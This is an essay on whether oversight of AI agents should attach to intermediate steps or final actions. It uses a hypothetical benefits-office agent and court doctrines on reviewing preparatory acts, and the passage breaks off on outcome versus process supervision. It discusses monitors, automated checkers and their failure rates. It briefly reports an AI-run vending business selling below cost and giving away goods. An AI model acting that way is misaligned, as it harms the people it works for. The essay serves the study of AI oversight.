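# Where oversight of an AI agent should attach: intermediate steps or final actions

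## What counts as an intermediate step, and what it means to oversee one

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, such as a search engine, a database or an email account. A chatbot answers questions with text, but an agent can also file a form, move money or delete a file. People now use agents to write software, run parts of a business and handle personal errands. Overseeing an agent means checking what it does and having at least some way to act on the results. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it does anything that matters to anybody, so whoever runs it has to choose whether to check the intermediate steps, the final action or some mixture of the two.

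Definitions of "agent" differ mostly in emphasis. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, stress that agents act with only limited human oversight. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emphasizes in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) that agents direct their own processes and use of tools. Under both definitions, the person who sets the goal does not choose the steps. With ordinary software, a programmer wrote the steps in advance, and an inspector could read them before the program ran. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so there is much less to inspect beforehand.

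### From a goal to an action

An agent is built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. The software around the model, usually called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a loop in which the model infers a next step, invokes a tool, observes the result and considers it when choosing the following step. ReAct, an early method for building agents, helped establish this pattern by alternating reasoning with actions.

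A user supplies a goal, and the harness passes it to the model along with a description of the available tools. The model may write out a plan. It then produces a request that names an operation and its details, such as "look up account" and an account number. The harness runs or refuses the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

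The model proposes an action and the harness executes it, so a check can run between the two. A *checkpoint* is a point at which a person or program may stop the agent before it continues. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses a narrower term, "human-in-the-loop checkpoint", for a point where the agent pauses to get permission, clarification or other input from a person. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, an agent's behaviour depends on the model, harness, tools and environment together, and a well-trained model can still go wrong through a tool with overly broad permissions. Testing the model alone before release therefore does not remove the need for checkpoints.

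A *tool call* is one request by the agent to outside software, such as a request to read a file or send a message. A *plan* is the sequence of steps the agent states before carrying them out. A *flag* is a label, score or recommendation that marks a person or case for later treatment.

An agent's *trajectory* is the whole sequence of steps it takes in one task, though developers often use the word for the record of that sequence as well. Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in the trajectory, and OpenAI's *Trace grading* calls much the same log a "trace". Anthropic distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The distinction matters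 for anyone who proposes to check only the end of a task, because reading the agent's closing message checks neither the trajectory nor the outcome.

Last, a *consequential action* is one that changes someone's rights, money, safety or data in a way that matters to them. This definition is based on effect, while "tool call" describes a form and "plan" a position in the sequence, so one event can fit two of these terms at once. Sending an email is a tool call, technically much like a request to read a file. If the agent sends an email telling a tenant to leave, that is also the consequential action, and quite possibly the last thing the agent does. Zhu and Cai make the same point about cancelling a booking or modifying a shared document, since either one changes other people's environment as soon as it happens.

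An *intermediate step* is anything an agent produces or does on the way to a consequential action. A step can itself be consequential, and such steps cause much of the difficulty.

### A benefits office

Suppose that a public benefits office uses an agent to look for incorrect payments. In one case the agent takes six steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What kind of event it is |
|---|---|---|
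| 1 | Flags a household whose declared income looks too low | Flag |
| 2 | Plans an inquiry into the household | Plan |
| 3 | Pulls the household's bank and address records | Tool calls that read data |
| 4 | Writes to an employer to ask about wages | Tool call with an effect outside the office |
| 5 | Drafts a finding that the office has overpaid the household | Recommendation, and so a kind of flag |
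| 6 | Suspends the payment | Tool call and consequential action |

The office in the example is hypothetical. The British benefits department stated in a written answer of 22 October 2026 (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026) that it does not use AI or machine-learning models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. But parts of the example have real counterparts. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, in Newsweek, reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in technology that uses AI to analyse food-assistance cases and flag potential problems. *Struggling to combat the code* (2025), a post on the public-law blog AUSPUBLAW, states that migrants in London and disabled people in Manchester had benefits suspended on the basis of algorithmic outputs. None of these sources describes a single agent that takes a case from flag to suspension.

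Blake's report also shows that a flag may mean little. The US food-assistance programme had a payment error rate of 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025. Most of the errors are unintentional, and the figure counts underpayments as well as overpayments, so a household that the agent flags at step 1 may have received too little.

Zhu and Cai distinguish the person or institution that delegates a task from the operator who supervises the agent, and both from the people affected by the agent's actions. In the example, the office delegates and a caseworker may supervise. The household did not request the work but bears its results, some of which occur before step 6. Once the agent has written to the employer, the employer knows that the benefits office is asking about an employee. Even step 3, which changes nothing in any database, exposes the family's bank records to a system that had not processed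 them before.

### Where, who and with what power

The usual phrase for oversight of an agent, "human in the loop," combines three separate questions: which step is checked, who or what checks it, and what the checker can do if the step is bad.

Zhu and Cai list the positions a person may occupy when overseeing an agent: setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching the agent work, intervening partway through, inspecting the finished product, or investigating after an incident. Each position gives the person different information. A caseworker who approves the plan at step 2 may see the words "check bank records" but cannot catch a wrong account number that the agent enters at step 3.

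The checker can be a person or software. Luo and Leon-Garcia describe fixed rules, which suit permissions and spending limits; trained classifiers, which can look for problems such as leaks of sensitive data; and language models, which can handle unfamiliar cases but cost more and are less predictable. They regard enforcement by classifiers and language models as probabilistic rather than guaranteed. In the benefits office, a simple rule could refuse any bank query about someone outside the flagged household, without the lapses of a tired human reviewer. That rule could not judge whether the draft finding at step 5 follows from the evidence.

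Oversight also varies in what a checker can do about a step. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, a check can allow a step, block it, amend it (by removing personal details, say) or pass it to a human. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, has a companion report on managing agents that recommends operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that stopping and reversing will always be possible. An automatic kill switch works only if somebody has specified in advance what should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. The weakest checkers may only be able to record what happened.

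The AI Act shows how these questions get bundled. Article 14(4), as Gardhouse and colleagues quote it, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can monitor its operation, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop it. (After a postponement, the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.) The article settles who checks and gives a fair account of their powers, but it does not specify which steps they must check. On this wording, an office might assign a reviewer to all six steps or only to the suspension.

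The answers constrain one another, and the choice of step probably constrains the most. A caseworker who sees the letter to the employer before it goes out can stop it or reword it, but one who sees it an hour later can only send an apology. Zhu and Cai observe that when an agent asks for approval after an irreversible action, the exchange is "notification rather than control". If an office puts the check too late, its reviewers may be unable to use any of the powers on the list, even if they have them all.

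### Every step, the last step, or some of them

One of three broad answers to where oversight should attach is to check every step, so that no harmful step goes ahead unexamined. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) offers an argument for this approach. Reviewing outputs does not reliably catch an agent's errors, and testing before deployment cannot list every sequence of actions a flexible system might take, so somebody has to assess the agent's conduct while it runs.

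That is a good argument for looking at steps, but it does not show that a person should approve each one, which the Singapore companion report considers impossible as chains of action grow longer. The report also mentions approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as approval requests repeat. Whether checking every step is practical depends largely on who or what does the checking. An automated rule can easily examine every tool call, but a caseworker who had to click "approve" on every database query might as well do the inquiry herself.

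Checking *only the final action* is appealing because it saves the reviewer time. She makes one decision, with the whole file available, just before the payment stops, and spends no time on inquiries that lead nowhere. Some current practice is close to this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers discussed review after the agent had finished more than any other form of oversight, and they rarely watched an agent in real time.

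This does not amount to an endorsement of final-only review, because the developers also set limits on their agents beforehand and drafted plans with them. They also broke large jobs into small ones, which the researchers suspect is why live monitoring seemed unnecessary. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The difference in setting seems more important than the sample. Developers can compare versions of their code, run tests on it and often undo a bad change. By the time the benefits agent reaches step 6, it has already read the bank records and written to the employer, and refusing the suspension undoes neither.

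The remaining option is to check *selected steps*, which is meant to focus attention where a mistake would do damage. The Singapore companion report calls for human decisions at defined intervention points, which should reflect how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build these systems, describes a common method in which the agent runs alone until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then stops to ask a person.

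Another design places reviews at fixed moments. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a review takes place when an agent intends to carry out a plan, but not when it merely reads or discusses one. If an important choice is unresolved, the user is asked about it before any work that depends on it goes ahead. Another review comes before the agent reports its results if, for example, it has carried out a plan, made 10 tool calls or worked for five minutes (an operator can change these thresholds). The agent itself records the findings, which is an unusual choice of checker. In the benefits office case, there would be a review at step 2 and another when the agent came to report. The letter to the employer falls between the two, as would the suspension if the agent carried it out before reporting. Both would go ahead unless the review of the plan had raised a question about them.

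Selection is the most plausible of the three answers, but it is incomplete because someone has to say which steps qualify before knowing how the case will end. "Check the consequential ones" gives little guidance when a flag that looks like an internal note may determine what happens to a household weeks later.

### Why look to the courts

Judges faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. Before officials decide anything, they also open files, plan inquiries, request records, write to third parties and draft findings. Lawyers call each of these a *preparatory act*, meaning an official step that leads to a decision but is not itself the decision. People who object to one sometimes go to court at once, and the court must then choose between hearing the case early and telling them to wait for the decision. American law uses the term *finality* for the requirement that an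 agency has finished deciding, with legal consequences, before a court reviews its action. This body of law is useful because judges have had to give reasons for stepping in or waiting, over many kinds of official step, including ones that did harm before any decision was made.

The analogy is imperfect. A court acts when somebody complains, usually after the step in question, while a checkpoint can stop a step that nobody outside the office knows about. It is also not settled how well the law handles automation. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, gave a lecture on where judicial review is and is not yet suited to scrutinising automated decisions. For public bodies, though, administrative law may apply to intermediate steps directly. *Tale of Two Automated States* treats the outputs of AI systems that help governments design policy as within the scope of administrative law, because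 they form part of processes that eventually produce official decisions, and notes that many jurisdictions allow legal challenges to them. If that reasoning extends to individual cases, the flag at step 1 could itself be challenged in court.

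## When courts review a preparatory act, and when they wait

Courts in the United States, the European Union and Australia generally prefer to hear complaints about a preparatory step at the end of the official process. A household that went to court over a flag alone would usually have to explain why it could not wait for a decision about its payment. Courts in all three places make exceptions, which are more useful than the general rule for deciding where to put checkpoints, because they cover steps for which a review at the end comes too late or has too little left to decide.

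### The rule of waiting

In the United States, the rule comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 statute on how federal agencies act and how people may challenge them. Section 704 lets courts review "final agency action." When a court does so, it may also review any "preliminary, procedural, or intermediate" action that could not be challenged directly. Someone who thinks an agency opened a case for bad reasons may therefore have to wait until the agency has decided the case, but can raise the objection then.

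A dispute over gasoline shows how much a company may have to put up with before it can go to court. In July 1973, during a shortage, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, issued a formal complaint against eight large oil companies. The FTC may do this when it has "reason to believe" that a company is competing unfairly. An administrative law judge then holds a hearing, and either side can appeal to the commissioners. If the commissioners order the company to stop, it can then go to court.

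Standard Oil Company of California went to court in 1975, while the hearing was still under way. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission et al. v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980) records the company's allegation that the FTC had given in to political pressure and had no real reason to believe the company had broken the law. According to the company, the FTC had questioned three company officers before issuing the complaint, and had demanded company records only 12 days earlier but did not wait to receive them. The company also said that a Treasury report later disputed the FTC staff's suggestion that the oil companies had contrived the shortage. It said the FTC's own lawyers admitted they had yet to obtain most of their evidence, and that the administrative law judge recommended withdrawing the case for further investigation, but the FTC declined.

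The company's grievance was serious, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether it was justified. All eight justices who took part ruled against the company, seven of them because the complaint was not final. The complaint was a "threshold determination" that the matter deserved further inquiry, not a definitive position on whether the company had broken the law. The company could still contest it before the judge, the commissioners and eventually a court. The complaint also had no legal force of its own. The company had to defend itself, but it could go on selling gasoline as before.

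The company replied that the matter became final when the FTC refused its request to withdraw the complaint. The justices thought the company may well have used up its chances to object within the agency, but that this did not make the matter final, because the refusal added nothing to the complaint's force.

The company also argued that years of litigation would do it irreparable harm. The Court accepted that the burden would be substantial, but followed older cases that treat the expense and annoyance of litigation as "part of the social burden of living under government" and do not count legal costs as irreparable injury, even when they can't be recovered. This is the hardest part of the ruling to like, since the hearing was still unfinished more than seven years after the complaint. But every company facing a complaint has to spend money defending itself, so courts can't use that expense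 to pick out the few cases that deserve early review.

Justice Stevens agreed with the result but saw a problem with relying on later review. If the FTC eventually proved its case, no court would let the company off merely because the agency had found its evidence after issuing the complaint. If the company won, it would have nothing left to challenge. Stevens thought the company was right that meaningful review had to happen immediately or not at all, and he concluded that Congress had intended no review. The majority did not fully answer him, because it left open what a court should do if the final order was sound but the complaint had lacked a proper basis. Section 704 therefore preserves the right to challenge an early step, but the challenge may be heard too late to affect the result.

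European law has a similar rule, dating from the European Court of Justice's *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of the European Communities* (1981). The European Commission, the EU's executive and competition enforcer, had opened a procedure against IBM and sent it a statement of objections, which sets out the case a company has to answer. IBM asked the Court to annul both steps. According to the Court, IBM had complained in an earlier request for interim relief of having to defend itself against objections that were "ill-defined and obscure" and that the Commission had no authority to send.

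The Court refused to hear the challenge. Companies can seek annulment only of measures that have binding legal effects and distinctly change their legal position. In a procedure with several stages, this is normally the final measure, which settles the institution's position. The statement of objections showed IBM that it might be fined, but the Court regarded that as a factual consequence, not a legal one. IBM could still raise any defect in the preparatory steps when it challenged the final decision. The Court allowed one exception, for a preparatory step that itself ends a separate procedure.

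### Why courts wait

The U.S. Supreme Court gave several reasons for this restraint in *Standard Oil*. The most basic is that early intervention deprives an agency of the chance to correct its own mistakes and apply its expertise. This reason depends on someone in the agency looking again. In *Standard Oil*, both the administrative law judge and the commissioners would have to consider the charges before any order took effect. The reason has little force where nobody takes a second look.

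Many preparatory steps also come to nothing. If the oil company had won its hearing, no court would have needed to decide whether the complaint was justified. The appeals court saw this as a reason to review the complaint early, because otherwise no court might ever hear the company's grievance. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that one of the main purposes of waiting is to spare judges unnecessary cases.

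The record is also usually fuller later. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) gives this as one reason why courts may expect people to use an agency's own remedies first. It also cites a 2003 case in which the Supreme Court refused to consider the Interior Department's general statement about how a law on contract disputes applied, because the justices wanted to see the department apply its view to particular contracts. A judge who waits can work from facts instead of guessing how an official will behave.

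The remaining reason is that reviewing each step separately would delay a decision on whether anybody broke the law. The trial judge in *Standard Oil* predicted that reviewing preliminary decisions, except in very unusual circumstances, would produce "nothing more than chaos". The Supreme Court was also wary of "turning prosecutor into defendant", since a company under investigation has an interest in putting the investigator on trial instead.

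Lipshutz, a lecturer in law at the University of Chicago, does not accept that these reasons justify as much waiting as American courts now require. In *Bypassing Agency Adjudication*, Lipshutz found at least 60 cases in the ten years to July 2025 in which courts relied on a doctrine about timing to refuse some or all review of agency action that was not yet final. These doctrines include finality and the requirement to use an agency's own remedies first. Waiting is therefore common, but the count does not measure how many of the plaintiffs would have won or how much time courts saved by turning them away. Lipshutz would return to an older approach, under which a court can step in as soon as an agency acts unlawfully. The person suing would have to show that the agency had clearly broken a statute or the Constitution and that its own procedures offered no adequate remedy, so anyone who could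 get an adequate remedy later would still have to wait.

### Advice that is final in effect

An official step can be final even though another body acts after it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court set two requirements for finality in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The action must be the "consummation" of the agency's decision-making process, so a tentative step does not qualify. It must also determine rights or obligations, or be one "from which 'legal consequences will flow'".

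*Bennett* tested both requirements because the disputed document was formally only advice. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, runs dams and reservoirs around the Oregon-California border. Two endangered species of fish live there, so the Bureau had to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about its operations. The Service replied with a biological opinion, an expert assessment of whether a federal project is likely to jeopardize a protected species. It concluded that the project probably would, and it proposed minimum water levels for two reservoirs. Ranchers and irrigation districts that expected to lose water as a result sued the Service, although the Bureau controlled the water.

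The Supreme Court allowed the suit. The Service had nothing further to decide, which satisfied the requirement of consummation. The legal consequences came from a statement attached to the opinion, which set the conditions under which the Bureau could lawfully harm some of the fish while running the project. If the Bureau ignored those conditions and harmed the fish, it risked civil and criminal penalties. The Bureau could still reject the advice, but it would have had to justify doing so and take the legal risk, so in practice the opinion came close to deciding the matter.

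In *Bennett*, the legal consequences fell first on the Bureau and reached the ranchers only through the Bureau's later actions. A step can therefore be final because it tightly constrains the next decision-maker, even if it does not order the person challenging it to do anything. A recommendation that its recipient is free to ignore will often not be final.

The boundary is not sharp. The Congressional Research Service describes continuing disagreement over agency guidance, which may not formally bind anyone. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., treated one guidance document as final in 2000 and another as not final in 2014. Some courts have also refused to review press releases and negotiating positions, reasoning that these are not "agency action" at all.

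### Whether the dispute is ready, and what waiting costs

Even a challenge to a final action may come to court too soon. Under a requirement called *ripeness*, American judges consider whether the issues are fit for a judicial decision and how much hardship a delay would cause the parties. In May 1967 the Supreme Court applied these considerations to several sets of Food and Drug Administration rules that the agency had not yet enforced against the companies that sued.

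In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner*, the U.S. Supreme Court let drug manufacturers sue at once over a rule that they must print a drug's generic name every time its brand name appeared. They argued that the statute did not allow the rule, which was a question of law that further facts about a particular label would not have helped a judge to answer. If they had been made to wait, they would have had either to change all their labels and advertising and destroy printed stock, or to risk serious civil and criminal penalties, as the Court later summarized their position. Because they represented nearly everyone the rule affected, an early ruling was also likely to speed up enforcement.

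*Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner*, decided the same day, reached the opposite result. Cosmetics companies challenged a rule that let the agency stop certifying the colour additives a company used if the company refused inspectors access to its factories, processes and formulas. The Court accepted that the rule was final but declined to review it yet. Whether an inspection was lawful might depend on why the agency ordered it and what safeguards it offered, and the agency had not ordered one. In the meantime, the companies did not have to change how they made or sold anything. A company that turned an inspector away would face at most a suspension of certification, which it could promptly challenge.

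The same agency had reached the same stage in both cases, so the stage cannot explain the different results. On the same day, the Court also let the same cosmetics association challenge other rules about colour additives. The results depended on whether the companies had to act immediately and whether a judge would learn anything by waiting. Oversight schemes that attach a review to a fixed stage, such as every plan or every final report, do not account for either factor.

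### Harm that a later ruling cannot undo

European law treats a preparatory step differently when later review could not repair the damage. The leading case began when ECS, a small chemical company, complained to the European Commission about its larger competitor Akzo. Stuart recounts in *Akzo Chemie BV and Akzo Chemie UK Ltd. v. Commission* that the Commission took documents from Akzo's offices during its investigation, and Akzo told it which were confidential. The Commission nevertheless gave some of the documents to ECS.

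In 1986 the Court of Justice let Akzo immediately challenge the Commission's decision that the documents were not confidential. Under the approach in the IBM case, Akzo might have had to wait for a decision on whether it had broken competition law. But the confidentiality decision was complete in itself and did not depend on how the main investigation ended. A later challenge would also not have protected Akzo. The Commission might never have issued a final decision against it, leaving Akzo with nothing to contest. If the Commission had issued one, a competitor would still have known what the documents said even after a court annulled the decision.

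The judges annulled the Commission's decision because the Commission had handed over the documents before Akzo had a chance to go to court. They did not settle whether the documents were confidential. IP Glossary's *AKZO Procedure* describes the practice that followed. Before disclosing information, the Commission must write to the company that supplied it and let the company object. If the Commission still intends to disclose the information, it must prepare a reasoned explanation. Because nobody could reverse a disclosure, the Court in effect required a checkpoint before it.

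*Cimenteries CBR SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1992) also concerned access to documents. A group of cement companies complained that the Commission would not show them its whole file. The Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, treated the refusal as preparatory and held that the companies could raise any breach of their rights of defence when they challenged the final decision. That seems right, because officials who withhold a document too long can usually correct the mistake by handing it over. If the refusal turned out to be wrong, a court could annul the decision, and the Commission could open the file and start again.

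A recent American case applies similar thinking to the hearing itself. In *Axon Enterprise v. Federal Trade Commission* (2023), a company argued that the FTC's structure was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court allowed it to go straight to a federal court, partly because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the agency was not equipped to answer that sort of question. The justices also reasoned that no later court could undo the harm of going through an illegitimate proceeding. They did not overrule *Standard Oil*, so the expense of defending oneself still does not justify early review. An FTC hearing may therefore count as an irreparable injury if a company disputes the FTC's right to hold it, but not if the company disputes only the evidence. The distinction is defensible, though a company that disputes only the evidence may spend years defending itself before a court hears its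 case.

### An intermediate decision that bound the next authority

In two cases from 2026, courts looked beyond a step's formal position in a procedure to decide whether anyone could challenge it. The European Court of Justice decided *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* on 10 February 2026. The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When a company operates across Europe, one national authority leads the investigation and shares its draft decision with the others. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, resolves the dispute with a decision that binds them all.

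Ireland's authority began investigating WhatsApp in December 2018 and circulated a draft decision two years later. According to PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs*, the draft proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. Several other authorities objected. In July 2021 the Board required the Irish authority to find additional violations and raise the fine. The Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million the following month.

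WhatsApp challenged the fine in the Irish courts and the Board's decision in the EU's General Court. The General Court dismissed the second challenge because it regarded the Board's decision as an intermediate act and thought WhatsApp should contest the final Irish decision. The Court of Justice disagreed. DeBandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges*, a law firm's note on the case, explains that the General Court had treated two separate questions as one.

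Whether an act can be challenged at all depends on whether an EU body issued it with binding legal effects on someone, even if not on the person suing. The Board's decision qualified because the national authorities had to follow it and because it dealt fully with everything they had referred to the Board. It qualified even though nobody could enforce it directly against WhatsApp.

A separate test applies when a company challenges a decision addressed to somebody else. The decision must directly affect the company's legal situation and leave no discretion to the authorities that carry it out. WhatsApp met both conditions because it had to change its contractual relationship with its users and the Irish authority could not depart from the Board's findings. Pingen (2026), in *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions*, adds that this conclusion held even though WhatsApp could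 also challenge the final fine in Ireland.

The Irish authority kept some choices, and PPC Land notes that it still set the exact amount of the fine. A step may therefore be final on one point and preparatory on another, so it makes more sense to ask what a step has settled than to classify it as a whole. The Irish authority had no lawful way to reject the Board's findings, which was a stricter constraint than in *Bennett*, where the Bureau could have rejected the Service's advice at its own risk.

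The right to early review can also burden the companies that win it. MediaLaws' *Judicial Review in Diagonal Composite Procedures after Case C-97/23* points out that a company may now have to pay for two cases in two court systems. The deadline for suing in the EU courts is two months, and a company that clearly could have challenged the Board but missed the deadline may be unable to dispute the same points later in a national court. Section 704 is more lenient, since a party can normally still object to an intermediate step when a court reviews the final action. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court, which had yet to consider whether the Board was right about WhatsApp.

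### A demand that did harm before anybody enforced it

The American case concerned a subpoena, a formal demand for documents. First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious charity in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. In 2023 the state's attorney general, who was investigating whether such groups misled the public, demanded 28 categories of documents from it. Some of these would have revealed the names, phone numbers, addresses and workplaces of most of its donors. The charity sued two days before the deadline. The lower courts dismissed the case because no state court had yet ordered the charity to comply.

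The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that result on 29 April 2026 in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. The attorney general had argued that his subpoenas had no force of their own and could injure nobody until a judge enforced them. The Court replied that a demand for donors' names discourages people from associating with a group "when it is made and for as long as it remains outstanding". The charity could tell its donors only that their names might or might not stay private. Several donors had said they would have been less likely to give if they had known officials might learn their identities.

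The attorney general later offered to narrow the demand, and he expected a state court to order him to keep the names confidential. The Court concluded that the injury remained, because reasonable donors would still hesitate if the official whose hostility they feared could read the list himself.

The justices distinguished two older cases, from 1927 and 1964, in which people had tried to block federal demands for information before a court enforced them. Those people complained only of what might happen later, and they could test the demand in court without suffering anything in the meantime. The Court also distinguished a 1972 case in which the plaintiffs felt threatened by a government programme, but officials had taken no specific action against them. A court may therefore hear an early challenge to a demand aimed at a particular group, but not one based only on knowing that officials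 gather information.

This ruling concerned *standing*, the constitutional requirement that a person who sues has a real injury, either present or imminent. The Court did not address finality under the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to federal agencies and not to state officials. The charity sued under a different statute, which lets people bring claims in federal court when state officials violate their constitutional rights. The Court called the question "narrow" and did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. It also did not hold that every subpoena injures its recipient, and its reasoning relied heavily on decades of cases about the right to associate privately. The ruling is good authority that an unenforced demand can do immediate harm, but it does not make every such demand a final decision.

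### Australia's wider statute

Australia has tried writing early review into legislation. Its Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 allows people to challenge a decision made under federal law and, separately, conduct that leads to one, which the Act defines to include taking evidence and holding an investigation. The Act also treats a report or recommendation as a decision if legislation requires it before a decision is made. On paper, these provisions remove much of the rule that courts wait for a final decision.

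In *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990), the High Court of Australia restored much of the requirement that a decision be final before a court reviews it. The tribunal had inquired into broadcasting companies controlled by the businessman Alan Bond. It found that Bond was not a fit and proper person to hold a licence, and that the companies were no longer fit to hold theirs. Chief Justice Mason, whose reasons carried the majority, interpreted "decision" as generally meaning something final or operative that the legislation provides for, which would ordinarily exclude a conclusion reached along the way. The finding about the companies was a decision because the broadcasting law made it a condition for suspending or revoking a licence. The finding about Bond was a step in the tribunal's reasoning, so he could not challenge it as a decision, even if it damaged his reputation.

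Mason also confined "conduct" largely to procedure. A person can object that an official is running an inquiry unfairly, for example by refusing an adjournment, but cannot use the same route to attack what the official has concluded so far. Mason worried about fragmenting the administrative process, which is the same concern as the American one about piecemeal review. That he limited a statute Parliament had drafted so broadly suggests that any court would find it hard to manage an unrestricted right to challenge every intermediate conclusion.

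### Three questions about an intermediate step

These cases suggest three questions to ask about any intermediate step:

1. Does the step settle what follows?
2. Does it do harm now?
3. Can later review still repair that harm?

This summary is the author's own, and no court applies it as a test. It combines rulings on finality, ripeness, standing and European annulment actions, which lawyers have good reasons to treat separately.

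Whether a step settles what follows depends on how much freedom the next decision-maker really has. That was the issue in *Bennett* and in the WhatsApp case, and the document's label did not resolve it in either. If the next decision-maker has none, a final review will mostly examine a choice that somebody made earlier, so there is a case for checking the earlier step even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

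Present harm alone is a weaker reason for early review. If a later ruling can fully put things right, as it could for the cement companies, waiting does relatively little harm. The case for early review is much stronger when the damage is permanent, as it was once ECS had read Akzo's documents, or when it continues for as long as the step remains in effect, as it did for the charity.

*Standard Oil* fits the three questions least well. The company bore a real burden for years, and no later ruling would have given back the money or the managers' time, yet the U.S. Supreme Court made it wait for review. The ruling makes sense only if the ordinary burden of being investigated does not count as harm. An oil company with a legal department can perhaps carry that burden, but a household living on benefits may not be able to.

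## Do the courts' reasons for waiting apply to AI agents?

Someone who wants to review only an agent's consequential action, and none of the steps before it, could borrow most of the argument from the courts:

1. An agent's steps relate to its consequential action as preparatory acts relate to an official decision.
2. Early checks waste effort on steps that come to nothing.
3. Checking the result exposes any serious defects in the steps behind it.
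4. If the final action is bad, somebody can stop it or undo it.

An overseer who accepts all four premises has little reason to review an agent's steps before its final action. But the premises are reconstructed from the judges' reasons for waiting, and the judges had government departments in mind, not software.

### Whether there is a final act to wait for

An official decision is usually easy to recognize, because a statute lays down who makes it and what form it takes. In the benefits office, that decision is the suspension of the payment. Many agents do work that involves no decision that is so easy to recognize. In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine for a month, choosing the stock and setting the prices. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts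 to people who asked, and the machine lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it gave away a PlayStation 5 and lost more than $1,000.

Each sale was final once the customer had the goods, but no single sale amounted to a decision to lose money. A reviewer told to check "the final action" could check every sale, which is close to checking every step, or wait for the monthly accounts, when the goods would already be gone.

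A better way to tell preparatory steps from final ones comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to repeal a rule on exports of advanced AI chips and models, and that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. Commerce argued that none of this was final. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the planned repeal was not final, because Commerce still had to follow the procedure for repealing a rule. It found that the instruction to staff was final, because Commerce could not point to any procedure for reconsidering it, such as a draft or a request for comments.

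By that standard, an agent's step is preparatory only if a person or program will reconsider it before it takes effect. The draft finding in the benefits case qualifies if a caseworker reads it before the payment stops, but the letter to the employer doesn't, even though the agent sends it earlier. If the office has arranged no later review, nothing the agent does is preparatory, however tentatively the agent words it. The first premise therefore holds for a well-designed workflow, but an overseer can't assume it holds for agents in general.

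### What an early check costs

Judges turn early cases away partly because lawsuits are expensive and the disputed step may end up having no effect. Software can check a step for much less. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a step-checker with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, on only 3,200 examples, each labeled for whether the final result was right. An office could run a checker of that size on every step of every case, including cases that end up having no effect, without taking up anybody's time.

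Checkers that predict whether an agent's step is good aren't very accurate yet. On tasks that involve tools, the best of them correctly located the agent's first error less than half the time. Fixed rules are more dependable within their scope. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives its checks from the kinds of input and output that each operation declares, so the software verifies a step instead of predicting whether it is good. But *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) cautions that passing a local check establishes only the property that its rule tests. For example, a rule that checks whether an account number has the right number of digits won't detect that the account belongs to the wrong person.

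False alarms also add up. If a checker wrongly stops one step in 100, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that takes 200 steps has about an 87 percent chance of at least one needless stop per task, and somebody has to deal with each stop. The objection about wasted effort is therefore still strong where a person does the checking or has to answer the alarms, but it is weak where software lets nearly all the good steps through.

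Nor does an inquiry that ends without a finding quite "come to nothing," since the agent has still read the household's bank records.

### Whether the result reveals bad steps

AI researchers have studied a similar question about how to train models. *Outcome supervision* rewards a model for a correct result, and *process supervision* rewards it for each correct step. The findings do not transfer directly to oversight, because a trainer is trying to improve the model's future performance, while an overseer is trying to catch a current error. But some of the experiments also measured how often a model reaches a correct result despite a bad step, which an overseer needs to know.

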